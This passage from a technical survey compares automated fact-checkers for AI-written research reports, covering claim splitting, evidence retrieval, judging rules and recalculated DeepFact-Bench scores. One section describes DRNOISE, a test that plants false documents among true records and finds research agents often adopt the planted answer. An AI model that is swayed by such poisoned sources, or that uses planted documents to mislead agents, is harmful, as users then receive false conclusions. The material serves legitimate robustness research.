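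Two examples show how a missing detail could affect a verdict. The documentation for Prometheus, a program for monitoring computer systems, states that sending data to a remote server increases memory use by about 25% for many users, depending on their data. A snippet could easily show the percentage without the condition. In the other example, the task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report cited a study dated simply "2024". The publication record showed that the study came out on 27 September, after the cutoff. These examples are hand-picked, and it remains unclear how often a missing qualifier would change a verdict.

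A sentence can also lose its meaning when a program takes it out of its paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe VeriTrail, a program that checks AI-written text against its source documents. In their example, the claim is that John Smith was the CEO of Company X, and the source sentence is "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010". Without the surrounding text, nobody can tell who "he" is or which company "its" refers to. VeriTrail therefore gives its judge the whole source passage, not just the sentence.

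Mira's biography might likewise read "She was born in Alder". VeriScore also gives its judge the page title, which makes clear who "she" is if the page is about Mira. The title wouldn't help much if the page were a history of Acme that mentions several women. SAFE and VeriScore replace vague references in the claims they check, but not in the evidence.

### What splitting a claim can lose

Splitting a sentence into separate facts can lose the causal link between them, as with the claim about Chuck Norris's karate victory. It can also lose a comparison, since evidence that Acme grew and that its rivals grew doesn't show that Acme grew faster.

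*MedSNIP* (2026) tests how splitting medical claims into parts affects fact-checking. On 225 causal or conditional claims, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.387 when it judged them whole and 0.304 when it judged the parts. The drop may have a more general cause than lost causal links, such as lost context, because the gap was almost as large for standalone claims (0.384 against 0.303), which presumably have fewer such links to lose. Some weaker models did better with the parts. GPT-5.4 also judged these claims without any retrieved evidence, so the test doesn't show how splitting affects a checker that searches.

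Splitting a claim can also introduce mistakes. Sun and colleagues discuss a claim about an unnamed actor who starred in the film *East/West* and appeared in a comedy with Anatoly Ravikovich. A system that split the claim linked the actor to an unrelated person, John Hanson. A program that splits the Acme claim could make the same mistake if it filled in the founder's name before looking it up.

Sun and colleagues' system does not split claims. On claims that need evidence from three or four articles, it beat all four rival systems, which split claims or work through intermediate steps. On two-article claims, two of the rivals did slightly better. This fits the idea that splitting works well for simple claims and goes wrong more often for complicated ones, though the systems also differ in other ways.

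There are at least two ways to limit the damage from splitting claims. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) have the model list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, including causes, comparisons, negations and the order of events. VeriTrail uses the parts of a claim only to help find evidence, and its judge gives a verdict on the whole claim. VeriTrail's approach seems safer, because the claim its judge evaluates still contains any relation lost in splitting.

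### How missing evidence becomes a verdict

Suppose a checker finds the passages about Mira but not the one about Alder. The claim is true, but the judge can't confirm it. Under the instructions in *ElementCheck*, the whole claim is "not enough evidence" if the search results leave even one part unverified. VeriTrail labels a claim "Not Fully Supported" if it finds no relevant sentences.

The Acme claim then counts as unsupported, and a user may blame the text for a search failure. If the checker finds all three passages only 51% of the time, even a perfect judge would have to reject 49% of true claims of this kind.

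Jiang and colleagues merged refuted claims with inconclusive ones because even trained annotators could not separate the two consistently. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator's label matched the majority label only 63% of the time before the merge and 90% after it.

Missing evidence can also lead a judge to accept a claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* tests this on HoVer claims whose evidence is missing one link. A model trained on placeholder text instead of missing evidence never recognised that the evidence was incomplete, and wrongly answered "supported" 43% of the time. A model trained on evidence with a missing link recognised 76% of the incomplete cases and wrongly answered "supported" about 10% of the time. People have not validated the test's labels, and both models were trained specifically for the test, so a general-purpose judge may behave differently.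 Still, a judge given evidence that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder might accept "France" because nothing contradicts it.

### A rule that counts words

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, describe a system that records which span of a source is meant to back each claim in an AI agent's answer. One of its optional checks is purely literal. It accepts a span if the span contains the whole claim or at least half of the claim's different words:

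(number of claim words found in the span) / (number of words in the claim) ≥ 0.5.

The check ignores capitalization, drops one-letter words, and treats "founder" and "founded" as different words. The Acme claim has eight words (the, founder, of, Acme, was, born, in, France), so a span needs to contain at least four of them. The counts below come from applying the rule to this example and are not in the paper.

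| Source text | Claim words found | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | Acme | 1/8 | Rejected |
| Mira was born in Alder | was, born, in | 3/8 | Rejected |
| Alder is a city in France | in, France | 2/8 | Rejected |
| The three passages joined together | Acme, was, born, in, France | 5/8 | Accepted |
| The founder of Acme was born in Spain | All except France | 7/8 | Accepted |
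| The founder of Acme was not born in France | All eight | 8/8 | Accepted |

The rule rejects every passage that helps establish the claim and accepts two sentences that contradict it. The passages would pass if joined, but the system tests each span separately.

Hu and colleagues deliberately chose a weak rule to keep it simple and transparent. In their test on 384 pairs of claims and spans, it accepted 32% of the spans that did not support their claim, while a version that also looks for conflicts accepted 7%. Looking for conflicts should catch the sentence about Spain, but it does not help with the three genuine passages, which the rule rejects because they share too few words with the claim.

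None of the snippet-based checkers described earlier gives verdicts this way, and a language model would be unlikely to accept the sentence about Spain. But word-based search ranks pages in much the same way, so it would probably put the sentence about Spain near the top of the results and the passage about Alder far down.

### Judging sources separately or together

A report that documents the Acme claim properly might cite three sources, one for each fact. Its score depends on whether the judge reads the sources together.

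*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores each cited source separately. A source gets 1 if it fully supports the claim, 0 if it partly supports it and −1 if it doesn't support it, and a report's score is the average over all its pairs of claims and sources. For the Acme claim, the sources on the founding and on Mira's birth might each get 0, and the source on Alder −1. The average would be −0.33 even though the three sources together establish the claim, while a single carelessly written web page that states the claim outright would get 1.

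This method works well for checking whether each citation supports a claim by itself, but less well for measuring whether a report is well supported. Fan and colleagues found full support in 55% to 71% of claim-citation pairs, depending on which of four commercial systems wrote the reports. Some of the remaining pairs may involve claims that their sources support only when taken together, and the scores can't show how many.

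Wu and colleagues instead let the judge combine sources, instructing it that "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises". With all three sources, the Acme claim would count as supported. Without the source on Alder, it should count as partly supported at most. The warning about missing premises is important because a judge that may combine sources could also fill a gap with a guess.

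Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. Two texts each mention one acquisition, and a third describes the company's strategy. Only the three texts together support the full claim. Their method, VeriTrail, works through evidence in several rounds, so it has to carry relevant source passages forward. If it dropped the text on strategy after the first round, it could wrongly reject the claim.

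The evidence for joint judging is mainly examples like these. Wu and colleagues did not compare joint with separate judging. When they left the verification findings out of the scoring, their system agreed with human readers on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, the same number as when the findings were included.

### When one snippet is enough

As with the Rodney King claim, somebody may already have put the facts together. If a web page describes Mira as "the French-born founder of Acme", the checker doesn't need any information about Alder. Encyclopedias, biographies and news articles routinely combine facts in this way for well-known subjects.

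A summary page can make up for a weak search. Suppose the checker finds the summary page with probability 0.8 and, independently, all three separate passages with probability 0.51. The chance that it finds the summary page or all three passages is 1 − (0.2 × 0.49), or about 90%.

The number of articles a test set lists for a claim can overstate how many a checker needs. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models built to use a single passage did well on question sets meant to require several. Their own judge reached 63.7% accuracy on HoVer without seeing any evidence, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

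A summary helps only if it states the fact being checked. "French entrepreneur Mira" gives her nationality, not her birthplace, and a hurried judge might confuse the two. The summary may also be wrong, and a checker that reads nothing else will repeat the mistake.

Summaries are also less common for the specialised claims in research reports. A sensible checker might look for a summary first and search for the separate facts only when it finds none, or when the summary's sources look weak.

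## How a deep-research checker works

A deep-research checker opens the pages it finds, so it can use the table, footnote or methods section that a search snippet leaves out. In most designs, however, the judge receives only a shorter text that an earlier step has prepared from those pages, such as a summary or a few passages. As with a snippet, the judge can't see any detail that this text omits.

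### DeepFact-Eval step by step

DeepFact-Eval, the checker from Huang and colleagues, gives a verdict on one sentence at a time. Its main version runs mostly on GPT-4.1.

The checker first reads the whole report to find the context of the sentence, whereas VeriScore sees only a few neighbouring sentences.

The checker then plans up to five search queries, which together should cover the documents that might matter. For the sentence about DeepResearcher, it might use one query to find the DeepResearcher paper and another to find descriptions of Natural Questions.

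The program sends the queries to Google and retrieves the documents. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, summarises each one. The checker keeps up to 40 sources.

A summary covers a document's main points and may leave out details that the claim depends on. A summary of the study on students' emotions, for example, would probably give the correlation but not how the researchers had grouped the emotions. To recover such details, the checker writes follow-up questions for each document and looks for the answers in the text. It might ask whether the emotions study measured positive and negative emotions separately, or what graded the answers in the DeepResearcher paper.

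Finally, the model decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it can plan new queries and repeat the steps once, up to a limit of two rounds, or ten queries in total. It then gives a verdict and a written rationale that refers to the documents. From Huang and colleagues' description, the model appears to base its verdict on the summaries and the answers to the follow-up questions, not on the full documents.

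The process works well in one of their examples. A report claimed that exact match and F1, two scores that compare an answer with a reference answer, are common for short answers but less suitable for long ones. (F1 here measures shared words.) The checker split the sentence in two, so no single source had to state the whole claim. It found two papers showing that the scores are common for short answers, and three showing that scores based on shared words agree poorly with human ratings of long answers. The second half requires a small inference from word-overlap scores in general to exact match and F1, but the inference looks valid.

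The two-round limit restricts the length of the chain of bridge facts that the checker can follow. For the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, the first round might find the company's page, which names Mira as the founder. The second might find her biography, which names Alder as her birthplace. The checker would then have no round left to look up Alder. It could still succeed if one page gave two of the facts, or if the model could place Alder in France without searching.

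Huang and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with catching the technical distinctions that decide a verdict. But they did not test the checker without them, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over other systems comes from the questions and how much from better queries or more sources.

### Choosing passages or delegating the search

For comparison, Huang and colleagues turned two general research agents into checkers. One is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that plans queries, searches the web and writes up what it finds, over an adjustable number of rounds. It chooses passages for the judge with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The judge reads the passages closest to what the program is searching for.

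This means the judge doesn't have to rely on a summary, but it favours passages that resemble the claim, so "Alder is a city in France" would again be at a disadvantage. A larger search budget doesn't fix this by itself, and it did not make GPT-Researcher more accurate in Huang and colleagues' test.

The other agent uses SmolAgents, a library for building agents made by the AI company Hugging Face. A main agent alternates between reasoning and action, and can call a search agent that browses websites and gathers evidence. Huang and colleagues don't specify what the search agent passes back. The main agent can assess the evidence directly if it receives quotations, but has to rely on the search agent's reading of the page if it receives only conclusions.

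### A checker that doesn't rely on citations

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that tests a report's statements whether or not they have a citation. A language model first splits the report into parts, keeping each heading with the text below it. An agent then goes through each part and picks out statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people. It is instructed to concentrate on the core claims that public sources can settle, so it doesn't check every statement.

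The agent receives only the part of the report it is checking and the research question the report answers, so it has less context than DeepFact-Eval. But it can follow evidence through more steps, with up to 30 turns in which to search Google, fetch the text of a web page or look up a Wikipedia article. It must search before it judges anything, whereas FIRE may answer without searching.

The same agent acts as the judge, so the judge has the search results and page text that the agent has collected. For each statement, the agent records a verdict, its reasoning, and the address and an excerpt of each source. The excerpt may be a quotation or a summary, so a person reviewing the verdict may still have to open the page. The verdicts are:

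- Right: the statement matches reliable public information.
- Wrong: reliable sources contradict the statement, or it mixes accurate and inaccurate content.
- Unknown: there is too little evidence, or the agent can confirm only some of the details.

The agent sometimes confuses Wrong with Unknown. One statement was that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines, and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometres. The agent confirmed the first half but found no reliable confirmation of the second. Under the rules, the answer should be Unknown, but the agent answered Wrong because the statement mixed a verified fact with an unverified one. This doesn't change the report's score, which is the share of statements marked Right, but it would mislead someone who wanted a list of errors to correct.

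Wang and colleagues ran the checker on 900 reports from nine commercial systems. The share of statements it marked Right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus, and every system had more Unknown statements than Wrong ones.

Four experts also labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73%, counting Wrong and Unknown as one class. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 of the disputed statements and sided with the checker on 70%. If the checker and the four experts were right whenever they agreed, the checker's accuracy would be about 92% (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.70, a calculation not in the paper). As with the similar estimate for SAFE, the true figure is probably lower. The reviewer's use of a language model may also have favoured the checker.

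In one disputed statement, a report gave the training time of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, as 2,788M GPU hours. The correct figure is 2.788M, a thousand times less. The human annotation was Right, but the checker noticed the error.

The checker can also be too strict. It answered Unknown to a claim that basic AI systems for sorting patients by urgency cost $50,000 to $200,000, even though it had found a page with exactly that range, because no academic or government source confirmed it. It also answered Unknown to a claim that such systems are effective at spotting people with life-threatening conditions who had not planned to seek care. The reviewer called this answer too strict because there were examples of success, but it seems defensible because one of the checker's sources reported that the performance of symptom checkers varies widely.

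### Learning when to search, read and stop

The designs above use written instructions to control the search. *OpenFC* instead describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that learns from practice when to search, visit a page or give a verdict. It can make at most 30 searches and visits in total.

In OpenFC, a search returns snippets and links. To visit a page, the model has to specify what information to look for. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, then reads the page and writes a summary for that purpose, with instructions to keep the relevant dates, quantities and qualifications. The judge receives the snippets and summaries, but never the page itself. DeepFact-Eval instead writes its summaries before its questions. Both systems can lose details that were never requested.

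In the first of two training stages, a larger research model works through claims, and GPT-5.1 reviews each step after the first before it takes effect. GPT-5.1 has no access to the correct verdict. It can approve a step or revise it, for example if the model tries to stop without enough evidence. The small model then learns from 4,361 of these worked examples, all of which reached the correct verdict and used more than three searches or visits.

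In the second stage, the small model practises on claims that it got wrong at least once in three tries. Each attempt earns a reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict is correct + *w* × (a bonus of at most 0.15) + 0.05 if the format is valid.

The weight *w* favours short searches, but only up to a point. It is zero for attempts with three or fewer searches and visits, so the model gains nothing by stopping almost at once. For longer attempts,

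*w* = 2^(−⌊(t − t_min)/2⌋),

where *t* is the number of searches and visits and t_min is the lowest number in any correct attempt at the same claim that used more than three. (If there is no such attempt, *w* is zero.) The brackets mean rounding down. If the shortest correct attempt took five steps, an attempt that took nine has a weight of one quarter and earns a bonus of at most 0.0375. Getting the verdict right matters far more.

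Across six sets of claims, the untrained model averaged 50.6% accuracy with the same tools. Average accuracy rose to 57.7% after the first training stage and 70.4% after the second. Much of the gain may be specific to the kinds of claim used in training. On new claims from the three collections that supplied its training claims, OpenFC averaged 84.1%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4 with its own search tool. On the other three collections, OpenFC averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1% (all four averages are calculated from the published scores).

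OpenFC averaged 6.7 searches and 2.4 page visits per claim, so it still depends heavily on snippets. Snippets may be enough for the short claims in these tests. In a comparison of training methods, one version visited 0.6 pages per claim and another visited 2.1. The first did about as well as the second on three of four collections and 3.4 points worse on the fourth. The two versions had different training rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading pages.

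| Checker | How it decides what to look for | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | Plans up to five queries per round, for up to two rounds | Document summaries and answers to follow-up questions |
| GPT-Researcher | Plans queries over an adjustable number of rounds | Passages chosen by embedding similarity |
| SmolAgents | A main agent calls a search agent | Whatever the search agent returns, which Huang and colleagues don't specify |
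| DeepResearchEval's checker | An agent chooses each step, for up to 30 turns | Search results and page text |
| OpenFC | A trained model chooses each step, up to 30 searches and visits | Snippets and page summaries written for a stated purpose |

### The right topic but the wrong evidence

A source can cover the right subject and mention the right names without establishing the claim. Huang and colleagues call this "fuzzy topical support" and say that general research agents are prone to accepting it. In their test, GPT-Researcher accepted 98.9% of the supported sentences, but only 66.7% of all the sentences it accepted were supported. Fuzzy topical support is a plausible explanation for why it accepted sentences too readily, but Huang and colleagues did not publish a count of errors by cause.

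A passage can closely resemble a false claim without supporting it. To test their annotators, Huang and colleagues altered a sentence about a study of 245 users of the language app Duolingo. In the original, perseverance was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered version, it was the primary factor, and age and motivation had little influence. Almost any passage from the study would match the altered sentence in topic, names and numbers, because only the strength of the finding was changed.

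Reading more documents can make this problem worse. Suppose a claim is unsupported, and each related document has a 2% chance of looking like support to the judge. If the documents are independent and one apparent match is enough, the chance of a wrong acceptance is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

for *n* documents. That is 18% for 10 documents and 55% for 40. The 2% is invented, and a good judge would weigh the documents against one another, so contrary evidence could prevent some of these errors. Still, a wider search finds more near misses as well as more proof.

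DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions should help to separate the two, but the checker made this kind of mistake in both of the failures Huang and colleagues describe in detail. One involved the claim, mentioned earlier, that some research proposes training reward models to evaluate long texts. The checker found the paper the report had cited, *LongEval*, and accepted the claim because *LongEval* describes an earlier work incorrectly.

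The error was in *LongEval* itself, so no follow-up question about that paper could have revealed it. The checker needed to treat the earlier work as a bridge fact, find it, and check whether it included training a model. It had enough rounds to do this, but it seems to have relied on *LongEval*'s description instead.

The annotator marked the claim as contradicted, which is also questionable. The claim was only that "some research" proposes training such models, so any other paper that did so would make it true. The annotator's evidence rules out one example, which shows that the checker's reason was bad but not quite that the claim was false.

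The checker's other failure was on the sentence that calls Natural Questions a multi-hop question set. In its rationale, the checker correctly confirmed the names of the question sets and the grading method, but it called the sets "open-domain QA datasets" and never addressed the incorrect description "multi-hop".

Reading the report may have contributed to the error. In the surrounding text that Huang and colleagues print with the example, the same sentence appears without "multi-hop", so a checker that used this text to interpret the sentence could have dropped the word before it planned any queries. Whatever the cause, the DeepResearcher paper was good evidence for most of the sentence, but the checker accepted the paper as evidence for the whole sentence. VeriScore's rule that every part of a claim needs its own support would have caught the error if the judge had applied it to "multi-hop".

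Evidence on the right topic can also lead a checker to reject a claim too quickly. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a report stated that surveys show only 27% of Americans believe AI has a positive effect on science and medicine. The checker found Pew Research Center surveys in which 44% expected a positive effect on health care and 17% expected one on the country as a whole. It marked the claim Wrong. But these figures come from different questions, and the 27% could come from another survey, so Unknown would have been the safer verdict.

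### Trusting a summary over the records

The reward-model error came from trusting one paper's description of another. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests how often research agents make a similar mistake when they could work out the answer from the underlying records. Its 100 questions are about invented businesses and organisations. Two separate sets of records lead to each answer, and no single record states it.

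One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can combine a list of certificates with delivery records, but some records identify suppliers only by a code, so it also needs the directory that links code V-73 to Brindle Components, the correct answer. With the other set of records, the agent can identify Brindle through payment accounts and gate logs.

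Each agent attempted every question twice, once with only the true records and unrelated background documents, and once with one false document added. For the supplier question, the false document was a short trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The agents had a search tool that returned five extracts at a time, each up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The last column below gives the share of questions that an agent answered correctly without the false document but answered with the planted error when the document was added.

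| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it could answer so few questions to begin with. The problem also appears in another agent design. With GPT-5.4 in MiroFlow, the open-source framework that DeepResearchEval's checker also uses, accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

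With the false document present, GPT-5.4's searches still returned at least one true record for every question. But it searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it answered 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 questions on which it had switched to the planted answer. So for most of these errors, the model could reason from the records but didn't collect them or didn't use them.

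*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of an agent that stops too soon. Suppose the agent needs *m* more searches to disprove the false document, and before each one it has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the planted answer. It then gives that answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If an agent needs five more searches and has a 20% chance (*s*) of stopping before each one, it has a 67% chance of stopping too early. These numbers are only an illustration, since the researchers did not estimate *s* for real agents. But the calculation shows why a larger search budget may not help, since an agent that has already stopped doesn't use it.

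Stopping early is only part of the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.4 had found records showing that the planted supplier's delivery was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It had also found that another supplier met every condition. It searched twice more, saw the late delivery again, and still gave the planted answer.

GPT-5.4 often adopted a planted false answer even when the source was weak. Among questions it had previously answered correctly, it switched to the planted answer on 84% when the false document was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and 54% when it was an anonymous forum post with hedged wording.

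Instructions helped more. A general reminder to verify the answer against the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction to check any answer stated in a summary against the individual records raised it to 67. But that instruction describes the exact trap in the test, so it would probably help less with other kinds of errors.

These results probably overstate the risk for an ordinary fact-check. Every question had a false document that was easy to find, and no document stated the true answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. The test also used questions rather than claims.

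Checking a claim could be harder in one respect, though. A report that names Orison Fabrication may have taken the name from the trade review. A checker that searches for the claim will then find the same review, worded almost like the claim, and it will look like confirmation. To avoid being misled, the checker has to find out where the review got its information and look for the certificates and delivery records, even though it already has a page that appears to settle the claim.

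## How the two compare on research reports

DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark from Huang and colleagues, allows both kinds of checker to be compared on the same report sentences with the same language model, GPT-4.1. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields: control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each claim is a whole sentence, supplied with its report as context. Another 323 claims, from five computer science reports, form a validation set.

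### Where the claims came from

The experts who labelled the test claims were PhD students with first-author publications in their area. Each wrote six questions on narrow topics they knew well. OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Gemini Deep Research and the open-source OpenDeepResearch then wrote reports answering the questions. From each of the three systems, each expert picked the report they felt most confident about checking. The 15 reports would therefore have come from five experts, so the labels in each field probably rest on one person's judgement.

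A report can contain hundreds of claims, so Huang and colleagues took a sample. They favoured claims central to the report's argument and claims that SmolAgents, one of the checkers in the later comparison, had marked as unsupported.

They also planted errors in 120 of the 621 claims. One error swaps the findings of two studies of antibiotic resistance genes in soil. Another changes a prevalence of about one gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. These errors are hard to notice because the rest of the sentence stays plausible.

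Of the 501 claims without a planted error, 27.0% are unsupported. This is probably higher than the share in the full reports, since the sampling favoured suspicious claims.

The planted errors may also have favored DeepFact-Eval, which reads the report before it searches. The excerpts that Huang and colleagues print beside their examples still contain the original sentence. If the checkers also received the original report, DeepFact-Eval could have caught some errors by comparing the two versions, but it is unclear which version they received.

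### The published scores

The table gives results for every checker that used GPT-4.1. The last two rows show cheaper versions of DeepFact-Eval that check five or ten claims at a time.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
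| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | 68.3% | 66.1% | 99.2% |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 58.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% |

The first four checkers are snippet-based, and all of them missed many supported claims. SAFE confirmed only 40.6% of the supported claims (its recall), though 76.3% of the claims it confirmed were supported (its precision). GPT-Researcher, by contrast, had very high recall but lower precision. DeepFact-Eval did well on both measures.

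### Rebuilding the counts

The percentages make more sense as numbers of claims. Huang and colleagues' results table doesn't give these, but the three columns are enough to estimate them. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then a checker wrongly rejects S(1 − R) claims and wrongly accepts SR(1/P − 1). Together these make up all its errors:

621 × (1 − accuracy) = S × [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)].

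For SAFE, the left side is 274 errors and the bracket is 0.720, so *S* is about 380. Seven other rows give between 380 and 382. The main DeepFact-Eval row gives 389, which rounding doesn't quite explain, but the mismatch is only two or three verdicts. SmolAgents is the only row that clearly doesn't fit.

The table below gives rough counts for the 380 supported and 241 unsupported claims. All its figures are calculated from the published percentages.

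| Checker | Supported claims accepted (of 380) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 241) | False support rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | 195 | 93 | 39% | 56% |
| SAFE | 154 | 48 | 20% | 60% |
| VeriScore | 141 | 55 | 23% | 57% |
| FIRE | 222 | 99 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 376 | 188 | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | 377 | 193 | 80% | 59% |
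| DeepFact-Eval | 335 | 56 | 23% | 82% |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 335 | 92 | 38% | 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 338 | 104 | 43% | 73% |

A program that labeled every claim as supported would be right on 380 of 621 claims, or 61%. Its plain accuracy would be higher than that of all four snippet-based checkers and only eight points below GPT-Researcher's. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, because the same program would score 50% on it.

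SAFE and GPT-Researcher both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-Researcher gives the judge passages picked from full pages, but by this measure, doing so mostly replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. GPT-Researcher accepted 222 more supported claims than SAFE did, but also 140 more unsupported ones.

GPT-Researcher did find useful evidence, but it required very little support to accept a claim. It accepted 376 of the 380 supported claims, along with 188 unsupported ones. If we overturned SAFE's rejections at random until it also accepted 188 unsupported claims, it would accept only about 318 supported ones. When GPT-Researcher did reject a claim, it was nearly always right. Of its 57 rejections, 53 were correct, compared with 193 of SAFE's 419.

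DeepFact-Eval made fewer errors overall than SAFE, entirely because it confirmed more than twice as many supported claims. It also accepted slightly more unsupported ones (56 against 48). Its follow-up questions may be why it could accept so many more claims than SAFE without accepting as many unsupported ones as GPT-Researcher.

The counts also make the cheaper versions of DeepFact-Eval look worse. When the checker takes ten claims at a time, the number of unsupported claims it accepts rises from 56 to 104. Recall hardly changes, so these errors account for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. That loss is only seven points, and Huang and colleagues describe it as minor.

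The planted errors also affect the comparison, because they make up about half of the unsupported claims. Without them, 73% of claims would be supported. If each checker's error rates for supported and for unsupported claims stayed unchanged, GPT-Researcher's accuracy would rise to about 78% and DeepFact-Eval's to 85%, shrinking the gap from 14 points to 7. Always answering "supported" would score 73%. The checkers' error rates may well differ between planted and natural errors, which the published results don't separate.

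### The SmolAgents row

Applied to the SmolAgents row, the formula gives about 255 supported claims instead of 380. Rounding can't explain a difference this large.

The makeup of the test set, as Huang and colleagues describe it, may explain this. If 27.0% of the 501 unaltered claims are unsupported, those 135 claims and the 120 planted errors make 255 unsupported claims in total. The row's figures are then consistent if its precision and recall measure how well SmolAgents identified *unsupported* claims. It would have caught 221 of the 255 and wrongly rejected 160 of the 366 supported claims, which gives the published accuracy of 68.8%.

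The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, SmolAgents is a strict checker, with a precision of about 86% and a recall of about 56% on supported claims. Huang and colleagues say that general research agents accept claims too readily, but if SmolAgents is strict, only GPT-Researcher clearly shows this. SmolAgents' balanced accuracy would be about 71% either way, better than GPT-Researcher's and worse than DeepFact-Eval's.

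### One failed fact fails the sentence

Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if a snippet-based checker rejected any atomic claim in it. This matches the benchmark's own rule for labelling sentences, but it turns modest error rates on single facts into large ones on sentences. If a checker confirms each true fact with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, then it confirms a true sentence containing *k* facts with probability rᵏ. Working backwards from the published recall gives the recall per fact that each checker would have needed (the calculation is not in the paper):

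| Checker | Sentence recall | Needed per fact, 2 facts | Needed per fact, 3 facts | Needed per fact, 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 37% | 61% | 72% | 78% |
| SAFE | 41% | 64% | 74% | 80% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 51% | 72% | 80% | 85% |
| FIRE | 58% | 76% | 84% | 87% |

If each sentence contains three facts, SAFE's 41% recall on sentences would require a recall of only 74% on single facts, which would make it seem a much better checker.

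The number of facts in each sentence is unknown. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) counts 4,956 atomic claims in 2,484 factual sentences from answers to questions, or about two per sentence. Min and colleagues found 4.4 per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. Sentences in research reports are often long, so three seems a reasonable guess.

The independence assumption is more doubtful, because the facts in one sentence often come from the same paper, and a search that misses that paper will fail on all of them. Recall per fact would then be closer to recall per sentence. If the facts always passed or failed together, recall per fact would be 41% for SAFE, and the combining rule would not lower recall.

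The rule also hides some wrong acceptances. Suppose an unsupported sentence has two true facts and one false one. SAFE accepts the sentence only if it accepts all three. If SAFE confirms 74% of true facts, its 20% false support rate on sentences corresponds to accepting about 36% of false facts (0.20 / 0.74²). Its balanced accuracy would then be about 69% on single facts, compared with 60% on sentences, but still some way below DeepFact-Eval's.

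Bad splitting adds to the problem, because a malformed atomic claim can make an accurate sentence fail the check. SAFE is more exposed to this than the others because it splits each sentence without using any context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares several extraction methods and finds that SAFE and one other, DnD, produced over 90% of the invalid claims. But only 1.1% of all extracted claims were invalid, so invalid claims can explain only a small part of SAFE's low recall.

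Huang and colleagues ignored atomic claims that SAFE labelled irrelevant, unless it labelled every claim in a sentence irrelevant, in which case they counted the sentence as an error. Some of SAFE's 48 wrong acceptances may therefore be sentences it never assessed for accuracy.

A less strict way of combining verdicts might help the snippet-based checkers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses a language model to judge the whole claim from the sub-claims and their uncertain verdicts, so that one doubtful verdict doesn't have to determine the result. It leaves the comparison with fixed rules, such as requiring every part to pass, to future work. Rerunning the four snippet-based checkers on DeepFact-Bench with this method would show how much of their disadvantage comes from the rule for combining verdicts.

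### Who decided the right answers

The experts were unreliable when they worked alone. Huang and colleagues hid 143 known-answer claims among the 621, including the 120 with planted errors, and the experts labelled only 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly. They must have missed at least 33 planted errors, because at most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been on the other known-answer claims.

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

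1. The experts label every claim without help. These labels are the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI checker judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it has to supply a rationale with evidence.
3. The expert compares this rationale with the existing one, and changes the label only if the checker has the stronger evidence or reasoning.
4. The revised labels become the next version, which is then used for scoring.

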